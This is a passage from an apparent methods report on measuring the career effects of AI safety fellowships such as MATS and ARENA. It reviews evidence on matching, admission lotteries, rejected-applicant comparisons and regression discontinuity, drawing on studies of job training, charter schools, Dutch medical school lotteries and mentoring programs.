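**Unobserved differences** add 8 percentage points, bringing the total to 20. Within each grade, fellows were 10 points more likely to enter the field than rejected applicants with the same record, and these grades hold 80% of the fellows.

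Matching can remove every source of bias except unobserved differences, so the estimate for the 80 fellows who have counterparts would still be 10 points too high.

Heckman and colleagues applied the split to the randomized trial of training under the Job Training Partnership Act. At four sites, researchers had also surveyed people who were eligible for the program but did not take part. The figures below compare 508 men in the control group with 388 eligible nonparticipants over the 18 months after random assignment:

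| Part of the gap | Monthly earnings |
|---|---|
| No comparable people | +$218 |
| Different mix of people | −$584 |
| Unobserved differences | +$23 |
| Raw gap | −$342 |

Unobserved differences make up only 7% of the raw gap, but they are large relative to the program's effect, which was just $44 a month. Among the controls who had counterparts, about 60% of the total, the unobserved difference averaged $38 a month. An evaluator who matched perfectly on the recorded characteristics would therefore have estimated an effect of around $80, nearly twice the true one. The $38 has a standard error of $63, so on its own it could be chance. In their wider analysis, however, Heckman and colleagues rejected the assumption that matching depends on.

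They also tested directly whether location matters by matching controls from Jersey City and Providence with eligible nonparticipants from Corpus Christi, Texas, and Fort Wayne, Indiana. After matching, the average error was −$216 a month, almost five times the program's effect, although both groups were still eligible for the same program. This is better evidence for local comparison groups than Glazerman and colleagues' regression, because little else changed besides the place. The choice of statistical method generally mattered less. With nonparticipants from the same four sites, matching and difference-in-differences methods were off by $39 to $77 a month on average. The exception was Heckman's own selection model from the 1970s, which was off by $521 in Heckman and colleagues' figures when applied to the full samples.

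### Eight designs compared

Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, pooled 39 within-study comparisons, 24 of them in education and nine in job training. They sorted the estimates by whether the evaluator had used a pretest, a local comparison group and rich covariates (recorded characteristics to adjust for). A close stand-in for the outcome, such as a state math test in a study of SAT math scores, also counted as a pretest. A comparison group counted as local if it came from the same market for goods and services, which for schools meant the same district. Covariates counted as rich if they covered at least four areas, such as demographics, education, income and health.

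Using or not using each feature gives eight designs. Zurovac and colleagues measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome and counted an estimate as close enough if it fell within 0.10 of the randomized trial's. In the table, they had first averaged each study's estimates for one kind of outcome, such as employment, which they call the hypothesis level. The last two columns predict how often a future study would come close enough:

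| Design | Average error | Spread of errors (SD) | Chance within 0.10, Bayesian model | Chance within 0.10, non-Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | −0.34 | 0.55 | 26% | 10% |
| Rich covariates | 0.17 | 0.61 | 37% | 42% |
| Local group | 0.06 | 0.24 | 38% | 46% |
| Pretest | 0.00 | 0.15 | 55% | 63% |
| Local group, rich covariates | 0.15 | 0.42 | 47% | 21% |
| Pretest, rich covariates | 0.09 | 0.22 | 61% | 99% |
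| Pretest, local group | −0.01 | 0.15 | 64% | 96% |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.06 | 69% | 99% |

The pretest is the most valuable single feature. A pretest alone did better than a local group and rich covariates together.

The two models give different estimates of how good the best design is. The non-Bayesian model treats each design separately. The Bayesian model uses information from similar designs and allows for more sources of uncertainty, so its predictions for the best design are more cautious. For single estimates, the best design has a 59% chance of landing within 0.10 in the Bayesian model and 86% in the non-Bayesian one. Averaging the estimates within each study raises those chances to 83% and 100%. A small program that runs one evaluation can't average out its errors, so it should plan on a chance of about 59% or 69%.

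The evidence for each design comes from a different set of studies, so some of the differences between rows may reflect the studies rather than the designs. Only three studies combined a local comparison group with rich covariates and no pretest. Zurovac and colleagues report that a later analysis of six studies that each tested all eight designs largely confirmed the ranking. The best design's estimated chance of coming close in that analysis was at least 90% at the hypothesis level, even in the Bayesian model.

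Whether an error of 0.10 standard deviations is small enough depends on the size of the program's effect. If about half of the people in a study end up working in AI safety, 0.10 standard deviations is 5 percentage points. That error is tolerable for a fellowship that raises the share by 20 points, but it could make an online course that raises the share by 3 points appear to lower it.

### Why test scores make better pretests than earnings

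A child who does well in math this year will probably do well next year. Earnings are much less stable among people who enter job training, many of whom enroll during a temporary dip. To see how much this stability matters, suppose the pretest and the outcome each consist of a stable trait plus random noise of the same size, and participants differ from outsiders only in the trait. Let $r$ be the correlation between pretest and outcome within each group (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Adjusting for the pretest then leaves a fraction $1 - r$ of the original gap between the groups. If the gap was 0.5 standard deviations, a pretest with $r = 0.9$ leaves an error of 0.05, and one with $r = 0.5$ leaves 0.25.

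Results from English schools are consistent with this. In *Lurking inferential monsters?*, Weidmann and Miratrix ran within-study comparisons on 14 programs, from one-to-one math tutoring to chess lessons, with test scores at the end of primary school as the outcome. Before any adjustment, the control groups scored 0.15 standard deviations below other pupils on average. After the researchers matched schools on earlier scores and other characteristics, the typical error was 0.03, and no error exceeded 0.11. These figures allow for sampling error, which the researchers estimated separately.

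Selection is often simpler in schools, too, because a whole school may join a program, whereas each person who enters job training has their own reasons. *Risk of Bias in Experiments, Quasi-Experiments and Natural Experiments Across Disciplines* makes the general point that evaluators need less information to model where a program operates than to model why individuals sign up.

A comparison can come close even when people choose their own program, if evaluators measure the reasons for the choice. In 2008 Shadish, Clark and Steiner published an experiment with 445 psychology students. They assigned some at random to a short training in math or vocabulary and let the others choose. Among the students who chose, the math training appeared 25% more effective than it was, because students who were good at math tended to pick it. Adjusting for everything the researchers measured removed 84% of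 that error, while adjusting only for data that most surveys collect, mainly demographics, removed 17% at best. The most useful measure was how much students wanted to study math or avoid it.

### A local comparison group for AI safety

None of this evidence comes from selective research fellowships, so applying it to them takes some guesswork. A local comparison group works because its members face the same employers and economic shocks as participants. In AI safety, living in the same city is a poor sign that people face the same job market. MATS brings people to Berkeley and London from elsewhere, and applicants from Toronto and Warsaw may compete for the same jobs. Two neighbors in Berkeley may have different options if only one can legally work in the United States. A better comparison group would be people at the same career stage, with the same right to work in the main hubs, who were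 looking for a way into the field in the same year, since hiring can change a great deal from year to year.

Evaluators should match people on where they lived when they applied. A fellowship may work partly by persuading people to move to Berkeley, and matching on where they live two years later would remove that part of the effect from the estimate.

Other applicants to the same round meet most of these conditions, but they can still differ from participants in ways that bias the comparison. *How Within-Study Comparisons can Inform Research and Evaluation Design* describes Anderson and Wolf's test of a school voucher program in which the randomized trial found no effect on math scores. Non-experimental comparisons among eligible applicants often showed significant gains. When the researchers included children who had never applied, the same methods tended to show significant losses. Parents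 may apply when a child is struggling in ways that earlier test scores miss, while applicants who use a voucher may be better off than those who don't. Fellowship applicants probably differ from non-applicants in the opposite direction, since they are already more interested in the field, but the choice of comparison group could change the estimated effect just as much.

### Why a good pretest is scarce

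A pretest is easy to find when the outcome is a skill. ARENA could give applicants a programming test before the bootcamp and a similar one afterwards. When the outcome is a career change, past employment is a poor pretest because few applicants have worked in AI safety.

Suppose 5% of applicants have already done paid AI safety work, and half of all applicants are doing such work two years later. Even if everyone in that 5% stays in the field, the correlation between past and later work can't exceed 0.23. Under the simple model above, adjusting for past jobs would leave at least three-quarters of the original gap.

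The alternatives are stand-ins for a pretest. Besides safety papers and hours spent on projects, an evaluator could record applications for safety jobs and offers already received. Recording offers would have identified the six ARENA participants who had jobs lined up before the bootcamp began. Publications are a reasonable pretest for how much research someone will produce, but a strong record in another branch of machine learning doesn't help much in predicting whether a researcher will switch to safety.

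Shadish and colleagues' result suggests also asking about motivation, for instance how likely applicants think they are to work in AI safety in two years if the program rejects them. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, since programs look for commitment. An evaluator could reduce the temptation by asking in a separate survey that the selectors never see. The survey could go out before anyone hears the decision, because a rejection may change the answer. How well such answers predict careers is unknown, but a program could start to find out by following up one cohort of rejected applicants and checking how many did what they had expected.

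## What happens when places are given out by lottery?

An admission lottery gives the evaluator a control group without needing a good pretest or a measure of motivation. The difficulties start after the draw, when some winners turn down their places and some losers get in by another route.

### Offers and attendance

Much of the experience with admission lotteries comes from charter schools, which are free, publicly funded US schools that set their own curriculum and manage their own staff. They must hold a lottery when more children apply than they have places for. *What Can We Learn from Charter School Lotteries?* (Chabrier, Cohodes and Oreopoulos, 2016) reviews 16 studies that used these lotteries. In Boston, one-fifth of the winners never attended a charter school. Some losers eventually attended one because they moved off a waiting list, entered a later lottery or had a sibling who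 won.

Evaluators therefore estimate two effects. The offer effect is the difference in average outcomes between everyone who won and everyone who lost, whether or not they attended. The attendance effect is the offer effect divided by the difference in attendance. Let $Z_i = 1$ for winners and $Z_i = 0$ for losers, and let $W_i = 1$ for people who attended, as before. Then

$$\text{attendance effect} = \frac{E[Y_i \mid Z_i = 1] - E[Y_i \mid Z_i = 0]}{E[W_i \mid Z_i = 1] - E[W_i \mid Z_i = 0]}.$$

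To see why the division works, suppose the invented fellowship draws 100 winners from 200 good applicants. Some losers reapply and get in the following year. Apart from luck, the draw puts the same mix of people in both groups:

| Type of applicant | Number in each group | Winners who enter the field | Losers who enter the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend only if they win | 80 | 56 | 40 |
| Attend even if they lose | 10 | 8 | 8 |
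| Never attend | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 50 |

The offer effect is 66 − 50 = 16 percentage points. Ninety percent of winners attend, compared with 10% of losers, a difference of 80 points, so the attendance effect is 16 / 0.8 = 20 points. All 16 extra careers come from the 80 people whose attendance depended on the draw. The other 20 people in each group do the same thing whether they win or lose, so they don't contribute to the difference between the groups.

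Comparing the people who attended with those who did not overstates the program's effect. In the two groups together, 72 of the 100 attendees enter the field, against 44 of the 100 others. This 28-point gap includes selection bias because the non-attendees include everyone who would not attend even if offered a place, and most of those people have lost interest in the field.

The offer effect is an average over everyone in the draw, and a director needs it when deciding whether to make more offers to similar applicants. The attendance effect is an average over only the people who would attend if they won and stay out if they lost. An evaluator can estimate how many such people there are but can't identify them, because a winner who attends might have got in the next year anyway. Dividing the offer effect by 0.8 to get the attendance effect also scales up the standard error, so the attendance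 effect is larger but no more certain.

The division assumes that nobody would attend only if they lost the lottery, which is usually safe. It also assumes that winning changes people's outcomes only by getting them to attend, which can be false. Chabrier and colleagues mention a study of one urban district in which lottery winners skipped school 7% less than losers before they had moved to their new schools, perhaps because winning had motivated them. An offer from a well-known fellowship could also help someone who turns it down, if employers treat the offer as a sign of talent.

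Evaluators also have to account for applicants' unequal odds of winning. A child who enters five lotteries is more likely to win a place than a child who enters one, and their families may differ in other ways. Studies of charter schools therefore compare winners and losers who applied to the same set of schools.

### Charter schools in cities and elsewhere

Chabrier and colleagues combined results for 113 charter schools and found that, on average, a year at one raised math scores by 0.08 standard deviations and English scores by 0.05. The estimates for individual schools varied widely, partly because many were imprecise. In one study of Boston, a year at a charter middle school raised math scores by 0.36 standard deviations. Black students in Massachusetts score about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations below white students, so three years of gains that large would close the gap. But a study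 of 2,330 applicants to 36 charter middle schools in 15 states, published by the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, found that lottery winners were doing no better in math or reading than losers two years after applying.

In Massachusetts, a year at an urban charter school raised math scores by 0.25 standard deviations on average. At charter schools elsewhere in the state, the average effect was −0.07, with a standard error of 0.09, so those schools may have had no effect or done some harm.

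Much of this difference seems to come from the schools that lottery losers attended. Charter schools had larger effects where those schools had lower scores, by 0.63 standard deviations in math for each standard deviation of difference. These scores accounted for about half of the variation in effects between charter schools in Massachusetts, and once Chabrier and colleagues controlled for them, whether a school was urban explained nothing more. The national study showed the same pattern in math, though more weakly. Among urban applicants in Massachusetts, the share proficient in math rose from about 30% to about 70% by eighth grade for those who won and attended a charter school, and fell slightly for those who lost and did not attend one. Among applicants outside the cities, the losers were the ones who improved.

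Comparing lottery winners with losers measures a program's effect relative to what the losers do instead. The same charter school would have a larger effect if the other schools in its district were worse, as would the same fellowship in a year when its rejected applicants had nowhere else to train.

Lotteries are less useful for finding out why a school works, because they randomize which school students attend, not how each school teaches. Many urban charter schools follow an approach called No Excuses, which combines strict discipline, long school days and a heavy focus on math and reading. *Explaining Charter School Effectiveness* (Angrist, Pathak and Walters, 2011) reports a survey of Massachusetts charter schools in which 71% of urban administrators identified at least somewhat with this approach, and no administrator outside the cities did. No Excuses schools thus tend to be where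 the alternatives are worst, so it is hard to tell whether their larger effects come from the approach or from the weak alternatives. When Chabrier and colleagues tried to separate the two, intensive tutoring was the only element of the approach still associated with larger effects. That is a correlation across a modest number of schools, and schools that tutor intensively may differ in other ways. Similarly, a fellowship that gave out places by lottery could learn what its whole package of mentoring, stipend and housing does, but not which part matters.

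### Schools that hold lotteries may be unusually good

Only schools with more applicants than places hold lotteries, and parents may be choosing those schools because they are better. Evaluators also need usable records, which a badly run school is less likely to keep. Of 77 charter schools that agreed to take part in the national study, only 36 had waiting lists long enough for them to be included. Another study could include only 16 of 109 schools.

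Angrist and colleagues also estimated the effects of the Massachusetts charter schools that lottery studies leave out. They first tested a method that adjusts for students' earlier scores and other characteristics, using it on the schools with lotteries. The estimates were close to the lottery results, so the researchers applied the same method to the other schools. Urban charter schools with well-documented lotteries seemed to raise scores more than other urban charter schools, largely because more of them followed the No Excuses approach. Nobody can check the method at the schools without lotteries, where selection may work differently. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that a newer or less popular program would do as well as one with several times as many applicants as places.

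Lottery results can also leave out many people within a single program. The Washington, DC, school vouchers from the previous section pay for low-income children to attend private schools. Fewer than 22% of the children who received a voucher in 2004 had won it in a lottery (Anderson and Wolf, 2017, *Evaluating School Vouchers*). The rest got one without a lottery, so they had no control group.

Families who apply to a charter school may also be more involved in their children's education than other families, and the school's methods may depend on that involvement. Evidence from New Orleans is more encouraging. Charter operators there took over failing public schools whose students had not applied to a charter school. Chabrier and colleagues report that a year in one of these schools raised math scores by 0.36 standard deviations, at least as much as a year in the urban Massachusetts schools.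 This estimate compares students at schools that had been taken over with students at schools that had not yet been taken over, which is weaker evidence than a lottery.

### Can other methods reproduce the lottery results?

Evaluators of schools may still need lotteries, because a larger test found a weaker match than the close one Angrist and colleagues found in Massachusetts. In *Using an Experimental Evaluation of Charter Schools to Test Whether Nonexperimental Comparison*, Fortson, Verbitsky-Savitz and colleagues (2012) took the national charter school study as their benchmark and replaced the lottery losers with other students from the same districts and grades. They tried regression, exact matching, propensity score matching and fixed effects, which removes differences between students that stay constant over time.

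None of the four reliably reproduced the lottery results. Adjusting for earlier test scores reduced the bias considerably but did not eliminate it. Anderson and Wolf add that the regression estimates differed from the lottery estimates by more than chance would explain, and that matching did slightly better.

This result is disappointing because the comparison students were local and had taken tests before the program, the two features that helped most in the previous section's within-study comparisons. Anderson and Wolf also describe a study by Bifulco of two magnet schools near Hartford, Connecticut. Without earlier test scores, most of the non-lottery estimates in that study were poor, with errors of up to 56% of the true effect. Adding the scores removed as much as 96% of the error.

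The conclusions probably differ partly because the average effect in the national study was close to zero, so a small error mattered more there than at the urban schools in Massachusetts.

### Medical school lotteries and applicants who try again

Most AI safety programs care about what people do with their careers, which is very different from test scores a year or two later. Dutch medical schools offer a better parallel. The Netherlands limits the number of medical students, and for many years it used a national lottery to decide who got in. Ketel, Leuven and colleagues (2013), in *The returns to medical school in a regulated labor market*, followed 25,491 people who first applied between 1988 and 1999, using tax records for up to 22 years after the lottery.

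The lottery was weighted by school grades. Applicants with the highest grades had three times the chance of those with the lowest, except in years when there were enough places to admit every top applicant. Winners therefore had better grades on average than losers, so simply comparing the two groups would give a biased result. But everyone in the same grade band and year had the same chance, so Ketel and colleagues compared winners and losers within each band. A program that wants to favor its strongest applicants can also use a weighted lottery and make this kind of comparison, as long as it records each applicant's odds.

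Losers could try again the next year, and 69% of them did. As a result, 41% of those who lost their first lottery eventually completed medical school, compared with 83% of those who won. Among applicants in the same grade band, winning the first lottery raised the chance of completing medical school by about 39 percentage points.

Completing medical school raised earnings by at least 20% in every year after graduation, and by almost 50% after 22 years. Twenty years after the first lottery, the gain was about €42,000 a year. Among the people observed that long, winning the lottery raised the completion rate by 41 percentage points. Many losers also became doctors, so the average winner earned only about €17,000 a year more than a loser with similar grades, which is far less than the value of the degree.

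Repeat applications also affect whom the estimate applies to. Ketel and colleagues estimate that 21% of applicants would have entered at least four lotteries if necessary and completed medical school once admitted. They treat these people as future doctors regardless of the first lottery's result, so the estimate does not cover them. It gives the most weight to the 23% who would have given up after one loss. These applicants also had the most to gain, because they earned less in other careers than more persistent applicants. If a fellowship lets people reapply, its lottery results will also be a poor guide to the effect on its most determined applicants.

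Losing a lottery for the career they want could discourage applicants so much that they earn less in any other career, which would make medical school look more valuable than it is. Ketel and colleagues checked for this using another Dutch degree with an admission lottery, international business studies, which does not lead to a protected profession. Completing that degree made a statistically significant difference to earnings in only one of 14 years, so losing its lottery does not seem to have done lasting damage. They acknowledge that losing the medical school lottery may hurt more.

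Applicants with high grades gained about as much in earnings from a place as applicants with low grades. Doctors with better grades were more likely to become specialists, but people with better grades also did better when they didn't become doctors.

The public disliked seeing excellent students lose the lottery. One girl with an average of 9.6 out of 10 lost three times in a row, which caused wide debate. From 1999, the government automatically admitted everyone with an average above 8. Even for earlier lotteries, Ketel and colleagues had to leave out the top grade band, because almost everyone in it eventually got in. Applicants with guaranteed places can't be included in the evaluation, because no comparable applicants were turned away.

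### Screening applicants before the draw

A selective program can screen applicants as usual, with tests, references and interviews, and then draw lots among those who pass. Winners and losers will have met the same standard, however subjective the screening was. If interviewers favored qualities that no form records, both groups were selected for them, whereas matching would miss them.

It matters whether staff screen applicants before or after the lottery. Suppose a fellowship has 1,000 applicants and 100 places. If staff choose the best 200 and then draw 100 of them at random, they can compare the 100 winners with the 100 losers. If they first draw 500 applicants at random and then admit the best 100 of those, the fellows will have passed a screening that the lottery's losers never faced, so comparing the two groups would bring back selection bias. The only fair comparison would be between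 all 500 winners and all 500 losers. A 20-point effect on the 100 fellows would average only 4 points across the 500 winners, which is much harder to detect.

When staff screen first and then hold a lottery, they give up the final choice among the 200. How much this reduces the program's benefit depends on how well they can tell the top hundred from the next hundred, and on whether the top hundred would gain more from a place. The Dutch results are a reason to doubt that they would, though medical school is a very different program.

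Lawrence Katz and colleagues have reviewed randomized trials of sector-focused job training, which prepares low-wage workers for jobs in a particular industry. The programs screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, and researchers then assigned places at random among those who passed. Participants' earnings rose substantially, and the gains lasted. The screening may be part of the reason, since it picked people who were ready to benefit. The trials don't measure what the training would have done for applicants who failed the screening, because none of them were in the lottery.

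### Mentoring for women in economics

The closest parallel to an AI safety program may be CeMENT, a series of mentoring workshops that the American Economic Association runs for women who are junior economics professors. The participants already have doctorates and are trying to build research careers in a small field. At each two-day workshop, groups of four or five participants with similar research interests meet with one or two senior economists and spend about an hour on each participant's work. The workshops also include panels on publishing, grants and tenure.

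The organizers designed CeMENT as a randomized trial from the start. At each of the six workshops held between 2004 and 2014, they removed incomplete and unsuitable applications, sorted the remaining women by research area and drew lots within each area. They usually gave places to more than half of each group, such as five women out of eight. They also told everyone that the choice had been random, which may have made losing less discouraging.

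Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, looked up the careers of 202 women who had won places and 163 who had not, four to fourteen years later. They found all but seven, mostly through university websites, CVs and LinkedIn. Of the 163 women in the control group, 42 had applied again and 28 had attended a later workshop. The researchers allowed for this by using the original draw, so their results are attendance effects:

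| Outcome in 2018 | Share of all women | Effect of attending (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 74% | +11.0 | 5.6 |
| The same, at a top-100 institution | 28% | +15.9 | 5.7 |
| Tenured anywhere | 55% | −5.3 | 5.9 |
| Tenured at a top-50 institution | 13% | +9.3 | 4.1 |
| Tenured at an unranked institution | 19% | −12.0 | 4.9 |
| Job outside academia | 23% | −9.5 | 5.3 |

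The workshops seem to have kept women in academic careers and helped them get tenure at better institutions, but they did not increase the number with tenure. Participants also published about 1.6 more papers before tenure, where the average across the sample was 7.3.

These are large effects for two days of mentoring, and Ginther and colleagues call the result remarkable, but there are reasons for caution. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on having a tenured or tenure-track job runs from almost zero to 22 percentage points. The researchers tested many outcomes and registered the trial only after it had begun, so readers can't be sure they would have emphasized the same results if the numbers had been different. They also revised the paper in 2020 after finding an error in the data. Still, the trial shows that a small professional program can screen applicants, assign places by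 lottery and follow careers for more than a decade, though this one needed six workshops over ten years to reach 365 women.

### Summer programs in science and engineering

Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022) studied more selective programs for younger people in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*. An unnamed elite technical university in the northeastern United States runs three summer programs for high school students from groups underrepresented in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). One brought students to campus for six weeks of demanding courses, another lasted one week, and the third ran online for six months, with five days on campus. The trial covered the summers of 2014 to 2016 and, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*, included 2,084 students.

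More than 2,000 students applied each year. After an initial screening, a committee ranked the best 600 to 750 on academic preparation and personal circumstances. Staff wanted every top-ranked student to get into one of the programs, so they and the researchers agreed on a compromise. The highest-ranked students generally entered a draw between the three programs, and the others entered a draw between the online program and a control group. In 2014 staff also admitted a few students without a draw, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

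This meant that the top-ranked students had no control group. The researchers used the online program as a common comparison, because students in both draws could be assigned to it. Among the top-ranked students, an offer from the six-week program raised the share who enrolled at the host university by 11 percentage points more than an offer from the online program did. Among the others, an offer from the online program raised that share by 4 points compared with the control group. Adding the two gives 15 points for the six-week program compared with no program.

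The sum is right only if the online program would have helped both sets of students equally. If it helped top-ranked students more, the true figure is above 15. Cohodes and colleagues looked for such differences and found some, but not consistently. This kind of compromise keeps the top applicants in the study but requires an assumption that a plain lottery would not.

The effects of an offer, in percentage points, were:

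| Outcome | Control group | Online | One week | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at the host university | 6% | +4 | +6 to +8 | +15 to +17 |
| Bachelor's degree within six years | 77% | +4 | +9 | +2 to +2.5 |
| STEM degree within six years | 52% | +3 | +12 | +12 |

The six-week program's effect on bachelor's degrees and the online program's effect on STEM degrees are small enough to be due to chance. Most students took up their offers, from 77% for the online program to 87% for the six-week one, and nobody in the control group got a place. The effects of attending are therefore only a little larger than the effects of being offered a place. For example, an offer from the online program raised enrollment at elite colleges by 9 points, which implies about 9 / 0.77 ≈ 12 points for those who attended.

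In the fall after the program, 93% of students in both the treatment and control groups planned to major in a STEM field, so the programs can't have worked mainly by creating interest in STEM. They seem to have changed where students applied. Of the students offered the six-week program, 78% applied to the host university, compared with 32% of the control group.

Even with a lottery, survey answers from the two groups may not be comparable if one group replies less often, because the people who reply may differ from those who don't. In the trial's first survey, 85% to 90% of the students with offers replied, but only 65% of the control group did. Cohodes and colleagues therefore based their main results on college records, which covered almost everyone, and treated the survey answers as suggestive.

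## What can be learned from applicants who were turned away?

Rejected applicants make a better comparison group than people who never applied, because they wanted a place at the same time as those who got one. But programs usually choose applicants for reasons that also affect how those applicants do later. In one job-training program, comparing participants with rejected applicants made the yearly gain in earnings look about 70% larger than it was. The comparison is much more trustworthy when a program scores its applicants and admits everyone above a cutoff, though the result then applies only to people near the cutoff.

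### Testing applicants against a control group

In the 1980s, seven US states trained women on welfare to care for frail elderly people at home. The women got four to six weeks of training and then up to a year of subsidized work. Staff screened the applicants, and researchers randomly assigned those who passed to the program or a control group. In *Program Applicants as a Comparison Group in Evaluating Training Programs*, Bell, Orr and colleagues (1995) used this trial to test three groups of applicants who had not taken part as comparison groups. Withdrawals left before staff reached a decision, screen-outs were rejected by staff, and no-shows passed the screening but never started.

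In the 1960s, evaluators compared participants with applicants who didn't take part, but they later abandoned the method. Bell and colleagues wanted to revive it because these applicants, like participants, have usually been through Ashenfelter's dip, a fall in earnings shortly before applying, unlike most low earners in a national survey.

They expected screen-outs to be the most useful group. Staff can reject people only for reasons they can see, so in principle they can write those reasons down. People who withdraw may have found a job or lost interest, and usually nobody knows which. In this program, staff had rated applicants' potential as home health aides from 1 (excellent) to 4 (poor). Bell and colleagues adjusted for that rating as well as for age, race, education, family, work history and past earnings. Their estimates for 1987 to 1990, after the subsidized jobs had ended, were:

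| Group compared with participants | People | Estimated gain per year | Standard error | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 1,826 | $517 | $202 | – |
| No-shows | 282 | $809 | $325 | +$292 |
| Screen-outs | 931 | $890 | $334 | +$373 |
| Withdrawals | 909 | $1,214 | $571 | +$697 |

Comparing participants with any of the three groups overstated the program's effect, because all three earned less than participants would have earned without the training. The no-show estimate came closest, but its error was still more than half the size of the true effect. The $81 difference between the no-show and screen-out estimates is far too small, given the standard errors, to show that no-shows are the better comparison group.

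Bell and colleagues estimated that the program needed to produce a gain of around $1,200 a year to cover its costs. An evaluator who relied on withdrawals would have concluded that the program roughly broke even, but the trial's estimate was less than half the gain required.

The direction of the error can also change over time. In 1985 and 1986, when many participants were still in subsidized jobs, comparing participants with no-shows understated the program's effect ($1,623 a year, against $1,902 in the trial). Some no-shows had probably skipped the training because they had found work, and their early advantage later disappeared. People who turn down a fellowship for a job could follow a similar path.

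### What the staff ratings added

Comparing participants with applicants who were screened out gave a raw estimate of $1,026 for 1990, while the trial's estimate was $469. Adjusting for background and past earnings lowered the raw estimate to $931, and adding the staff ratings lowered it to $768. Over the four years after the program, adding the ratings removed between 5% and 35% of the error left by the other adjustments.

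The ratings help somewhat, but the exact figures are not stable. In *Using Data on Applicants to Training Programs to Measure the Program's Effect*, an earlier analysis of the same trial, Cain, Bell and colleagues (1993) found that the ratings removed 26% of the error in 1987 and 46% in 1988. The 1995 book corrects those figures to 17% for 1987 and 5% for 1988.

Adjusting for background and past earnings made the withdrawal estimates worse. It raised the estimate for 1990 from $852 to $2,337. Recorded differences between people who withdrew and participants had been lowering the estimate, while hidden differences had been raising it. The adjustment removed only the recorded differences, so they no longer offset the hidden ones.

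The ratings might have been more useful if staff had kept better records. Staff did not rate 36% of the screen-outs. Of those they did rate, they rejected 44% despite rating them good or excellent, while about 14% of the people they admitted were rated fair or poor. Either staff used the scale inconsistently or they based their decisions partly on something they never wrote down.

Bell and colleagues recommend rating applicants on a finer scale, such as one with ten points, because a scale with very few steps does little more than repeat the decision to accept or reject. Staff should rate everyone early, before people drop out, using the criteria they actually apply, however subjective. The program should also record who gave each rating. A fellowship could do this cheaply, and the ratings would capture some of what a mentor sees in an interview but a CV does not show.

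Inconsistent standards between reviewers can help an evaluator. Suppose one reviewer accepts everyone rated 50 or more out of 100 and another accepts everyone rated 30 or more. An applicant rated 40 then gets in only if the second reviewer reads the application. If the program assigns applications to reviewers without regard to their content, the evaluator can compare applicants rated between the two cutoffs who got in with those who didn't, as in a small experiment. This works only if both reviewers mean the same thing by a given rating.

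### How a cutoff creates a fair comparison

A score can do more than improve an adjustment if it decides who gets in. Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced regression discontinuity in 1960 to study students who had narrowly won or missed recognition in a US scholarship competition. To see how it works, suppose the invented fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70:

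| Score | Admitted | Enter the field | Would enter without the fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | 30% | 30% |
| 65 | No | 35% | 35% |
| 70 | Yes | 60% | 40% (unobserved) |
| 75 | Yes | 65% | 45% (unobserved) |
| 80 | Yes | 70% | 50% (unobserved) |

The evaluator fits one line to the outcomes of rejected applicants and another to those of admitted applicants. Among rejected applicants, the share who enter the field rises by 1 percentage point for each point of score, so their line reaches 40% at the cutoff score of 70. The line for admitted applicants starts at 60% at the same score. The program effect for people who score 70 is the gap between the lines, 20 percentage points.

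Comparing applicants who scored 65 with those who scored 70 would give an estimate of 25 points, because the higher scorers were more likely to enter the field anyway. If each score had the same number of applicants, comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would give 32.5 points.

Most programs make exceptions, and some people turn down their places. Suppose 80% of the people just above the cutoff take part, and 10% of those just below it get in because a mentor insists. Crossing the cutoff then raises participation by only 70 percentage points. The share who enter the field is 56% just above the cutoff and 42% just below it, a jump of 14 points. Dividing one jump by the other gives 14 / 0.7 = 20 points. With $S_i$ for the score and $c$ for the cutoff, the general formula is

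$$\text{effect at the cutoff} = \frac{\lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y_i \mid S_i = s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y_i \mid S_i = s]}{\lim_{s \downarrow c} E[W_i \mid S_i = s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[W_i \mid S_i = s]},$$

where $s \downarrow c$ means approaching the cutoff from above and $s \uparrow c$ from below. This is the attendance effect from the admission lotteries, with landing just above the cutoff in place of winning the draw.

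The comparison is fair if there would have been no jump in outcomes at 70 without the fellowship. An evaluator can look for signs that staff raised favorites' scores to get them over the cutoff. These include an unusually large number of people just above it, or a jump there in something the fellowship cannot have changed, such as earlier publications. The comparison also fails if the same cutoff decides something else. For example, if everyone with at least 70 also gets an introduction to employers, the jump in outcomes includes the effect of the introduction.

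Even when nobody interferes with the scores, the evaluator can mistake a curve for a jump. If people's prospects rise steeply between scores of 65 and 75 for reasons unrelated to the program, fitting a straight line on each side of the cutoff may show a gap at 70 that does not exist. Using only applicants close to the cutoff reduces this risk but leaves fewer people to study, and this design already needs many more applicants than a lottery does.

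No applicant who scored 90 in this example was rejected, so to estimate the effect on fellows with that score, an evaluator would have to extend the rejected applicants' line 20 points beyond the data. The jump at 70 is still useful for deciding whether to add or cut places, because those decisions affect people near the cutoff.

### How accurate is it?

When its conditions hold, regression discontinuity produces results very close to those of randomized trials. *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Chaplin, Cook and colleagues, 2018) pooled 15 within-study comparisons that estimated effects at the same cutoff with both methods. The average error was below 0.01 standard deviations, though individual estimates varied more, especially in small samples. When Chaplin and colleagues pulled each study's estimate toward the others to reduce the role of luck,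 every estimate was within 0.07 standard deviations of the trial's. If half of all applicants enter the field, 0.07 standard deviations is 3.5 percentage points.

This is a better record than matching has, but in a blog post about the paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) warns against reading too much into it. The 15 studies show that the method works in well-chosen settings, he points out, but they are little evidence of how well it works where its assumptions fail. He also notes that the paper's first author calls fewer than 1,100 observations a small sample. ARENA had 571 applicants for its summer 2026 bootcamp, most of them presumably far from the cutoff. A program that ran this analysis on one cohort would lose much of the accuracy that Chaplin and colleagues found, even with a clean cutoff.

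### Near misses in science funding

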